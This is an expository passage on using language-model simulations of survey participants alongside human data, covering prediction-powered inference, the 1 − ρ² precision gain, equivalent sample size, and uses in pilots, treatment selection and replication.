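Researchers can also combine a model's predictions with data from people. The best-known method, prediction-powered inference, requires a small sample with both human answers and model predictions, and a larger one with predictions only. *Demystifying Prediction-Powered Inference* explains that this data structure defines the method, whatever the field or the model. When the predictions are simulated answers to an experiment, the method is also called a mixed-subjects design.

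For the tax experiment, it could work as follows:

1. The team runs the experiment with 400 people. The promise of school meals raises support by 6 points.
2. A model simulates the same 400 people, each reading the message that the real person read. The simulated effect is 10 points.
3. The model simulates 10,000 more people from the same population. The simulated effect is 9 points.
4. The 400 people show that the simulation is 4 points too high, so the team subtracts 4 from 9 and gets 5 points.

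The same calculation is easier to understand when written as 6 + (9 − 10) = 5. The simulated effect is 1 point larger among the 400 people than in the larger sample. The group that read the long message may, by chance, have included more parents, whom the model predicts to be more supportive. If so, the human estimate of 6 points is probably slightly too high as well.

The model's bias cancels out because any exaggeration affects both the 9 and the 10, so the difference between them is still zero on average. This works only if the 400 people are a random sample of the population that the team simulates and the team uses the same model and prompts for both samples.

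The model may also deserve less influence than this calculation gives it. The general formula has a weight, w:

estimate = human effect + w · (simulated effect in the large sample − simulated effect in the human sample).

The team ignores the model if w = 0 and applies the full correction, as in the example, if w = 1. With w = 0.5, the estimate would be 5.5 points.

### How many people is a simulation worth?

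Let ρ be the correlation between people's answers and the simulated answers for the same people, within each condition. If n people are in a condition, their answers have a standard deviation of σ_H and the simulated answers one of σ_M, then with unlimited simulated answers the corrected average has a variance of

(σ_H² − 2wρσ_Hσ_M + w²σ_M²) / n.

This is smallest when w = ρσ_H/σ_M, which gives

(σ_H² / n) · (1 − ρ²).

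Without the model, the variance would be σ_H²/n. The best possible correction therefore multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², so n people with the model give as precise an estimate as n/(1 − ρ²) people without it.

| ρ | 100 people are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 101 |
| 0.2 | 104 |
| 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 196 |

The correlation in this formula is between predicted and actual individual responses, not between predicted and observed treatment effects. Using GPT-4's 0.85 from the survey archive, which is a correlation between effects, would wrongly make 100 people worth 360. If a model predicts every treatment effect perfectly but gives everyone in a group the same rating, its correlation with the effects is 1. However, its simulated effect is the same in both samples, so the correction is always zero and 100 people are worth exactly 100. A model that predicts no effect for any treatment,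 but whose predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with individual responses, makes 100 people worth 133.

Models are not very good at predicting how individuals differ. Even the digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested reached a correlation of only 0.20. Predictions with that correlation would reduce the sample needed to detect an effect of 0.1 SD from 1,570 people per group to about 1,510.

A poorly chosen weight can make the estimate less precise than it would be without the model. If ρ is 0.2 and the simulated answers vary as much as the human ones, the full correction (w = 1) multiplies the estimate's variance by 1.6, so 100 people give only about the precision that 63 would without the model. When the simulated and human answers vary equally, the full correction helps only if ρ is above 0.5.

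The number of simulated people matters much less. With n real people and N extra simulated people in each condition, the variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ²·N/(N + n) instead of 1 − ρ². If ρ is 0.5, then 100 real people give the same precision as 114 with 100 extra simulated people, 129 with 900, and never more than 133. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) analyses when several such corrections improve precision, including ones with separate weights for each condition. It also provides software that helps researchers divide a budget between recruiting people and generating predictions.

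The language model computes a simulated answer from a person's profile and the message they read, so within a condition the answer works like any other background variable. Researchers already use regression to adjust for background variables, and the same 1 − ρ² formula applies. The language model therefore adds something only if it predicts people's answers better than a regression on the same profiles would. This is most likely in small samples, which have too few people to fit a good regression.

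### Exploring and confirming

Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers need this kind of correction for confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis set out in advance. Even a model that closely imitates people in one setting may still make systematic errors in another. With the correction, the estimate remains unbiased even if the model is biased, as long as the correction's assumptions hold. They also warn that the gain in precision may be modest because people's behaviour varies so much.

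They consider uncorrected simulations more suitable for exploratory research, where the aim is to decide what to study next. In what they call simulate-then-validate, a team simulates many possible studies and runs the most promising ones with people. If a simulation is wrong, the team wastes some money but doesn't publish the wrong result.

The correction can't help with some of the most ambitious proposals for simulated participants. Hullman and colleagues cite suggestions to simulate people in the past, elites who rarely answer surveys, and experiments that would be unethical to run. Researchers can get few or no human answers for these, so they have little to correct the model with and must argue from how well it did elsewhere.

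### A test on three foreign-policy experiments

Zhu and colleagues tried the correction on their GPT-4o simulations of three foreign-policy experiments. They treated the effect in the full human sample as the truth, then checked how close they could get to it using only part of that sample.

For people who decided alone, the uncorrected simulation had a typical error of 0.224 on the outcome scales. Correcting it with a quarter of the human answers halved the error to 0.112, and using three quarters reduced it to 0.038. A fairer test of the correction is to compare it with using the same human answers without a model. The table gives the average errors for a quarter of the human sample.

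| Estimate | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| People only | 0.086 |
| People and model, with a weight estimated from the data | 0.085 |
| People and model, with the full correction | 0.100 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the human answers. The estimated weights on the simulated answers were small, with medians of 0.11 to 0.12. If the simulated answers varied as much as the human ones, these weights would imply a ρ of about the same size. Adding simulated answers to data from 100 people would then be about as informative as having data from 101 people.

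Zhu and colleagues also tested human samples in which certain kinds of people were over-represented. They created 16 kinds of skewed sample and drew 120,000 samples in all, applying the full correction each time. The average error was higher with the model than without it for every experiment and every sample size, even though a model can simulate the people who are missing. The correction moved the estimate in the right direction in 53.9% of draws but reduced the error in only 40.7%. In the 13.2% of draws where it moved the estimate in the right direction without reducing the error, it must have been at least twice as large as it should have been. A smaller weight would have reduced this overshooting, but a correction that points the right way only 54% of the time would help little at any weight.

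### Measuring a model's knowledge in people

Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, propose a different way to express a model's value in terms of human data. They ask how many people's data a conventional machine-learning algorithm needs before it predicts as accurately as the language model, which has had no data from the task. They call this number the equivalent sample size:

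N* = the smallest N for which error(algorithm trained on N people) ≤ error(language model).

One test used a long-running American household survey. The prompt described a respondent with details such as age, job, education and family, then asked, for example, whether that person owned a home. The equivalent sample size was about 600 people for home ownership but only about 20 for hourly wages. So the same model can be worth a fair amount of human data for one question and almost none for another, even for the same people.

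An equivalent sample size of 600 compares how accurately two methods predict individuals, so it doesn't mean that simulated answers can replace a survey of 600 people. Such a survey would estimate the national rate of home ownership to within about 4 percentage points, whereas the model's average could be off by much more without anyone knowing. The equivalent sample size also depends on the algorithm used for comparison, since a better algorithm needs data from fewer people to match the model's accuracy.

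Gao, Han and Liang extend the measure to treatment effects. They score predictions against a transformed outcome because each person reads only one message, so nobody can observe the effect on that person. With equal random assignment, a common version doubles the rating of everyone who read the long message and multiplies the other ratings by −2. In the tax experiment, the averages of 51 and 46 become 102 and −92, and the average of those two is 5, the treatment effect. The transformed values for individuals are extremely noisy, so measuring how well a model predicts who responds to a treatment takes a lot of data.

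### Pilots, treatments and replications

Ashokkumar and colleagues asked 460 social scientists how they would probably use model predictions and what risks they saw. They then used their two archives to assess three uses: pilot testing, choosing interventions, and finding effects that need replication. They concluded that models can supplement experimental methods, but not that models can replace them.

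A pilot study is a rather weak source of information about effects, so a model doesn't have to be very accurate to compete with one. With m people per group, a pilot's estimate has a standard error of √(2/m) in units of the outcome's SD. If the true effects have a standard deviation of τ, a pilot ranks them as well as a model with correlation r when

m = 2r² / (τ²·(1 − r²)).

The table uses GPT-4's correlations from the 2024 version of the study and assumed values of τ.

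| Treatments | Assumed τ | r | Equivalent pilot, people per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied survey experiments | 0.20 SD | 0.85 | 130 |
| Similar messages in a survey | 0.05 SD | 0.47 | 230 |
| Similar treatments in the field | 0.05 SD | 0.27 | 60 |

A pilot would need about 4,600 people to match even a correlation of 0.47 for 20 similar messages, though doubling τ would divide that number by four. This comparison covers only the ranking of the messages. GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the actual effects, whereas a pilot isn't systematically wrong about effect size. A pilot also shows whether people misread a question or give up halfway. Hullman and colleagues suggest that simulations could reveal such misunderstandings too, but models and people don't always have trouble with the same things.

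When choosing treatments, it is safer to use a model to narrow the options than to make the final choice. Suppose a team has 20 messages but can test only 10 on people, and it tests the 10 that the model ranks highest. If predictions and effects are roughly normally distributed, the best message will be among those 10 about 83% of the time when r = 0.47 and about 70% of the time when r = 0.27, compared with 50% for a random choice. The team won't learn whether it discarded good messages unless it also tests a few of the low-ranked ones. It could also use those results to rescale the model's later predictions. A model that can pick out effective messages could also help people who want to spread harmful ones.

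Model predictions can also help decide which published findings to test again. Suppose a study reports an effect of 0.40 SD with a standard error of 0.10, and a model's rescaled forecast is 0.10 SD with a typical error of 0.10. If the two errors are unrelated, the best estimate is halfway between, at 0.25 SD. The finding is then a good candidate for replication, and the new study would need about 250 people per group, instead of the roughly 100 needed for an effect of 0.40 SD.

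*Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) proposes using simulated samples to help judge whether a study will replicate. Its example of a success is Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 problem about lives saved or lost, which appears in many textbooks, so the model may only be recalling the result. Likewise, in the calculation above, if the model has seen the published effect of 0.40 and its forecast moves towards that figure, treating the forecast as independent support counts the same evidence twice. Most findings that people want to replicate are old enough to be in the training data, so a model's disagreement is more informative than its agreement. But models also often predict effects that people don't show, so some false findings will pass this check even if the model has never read about them.
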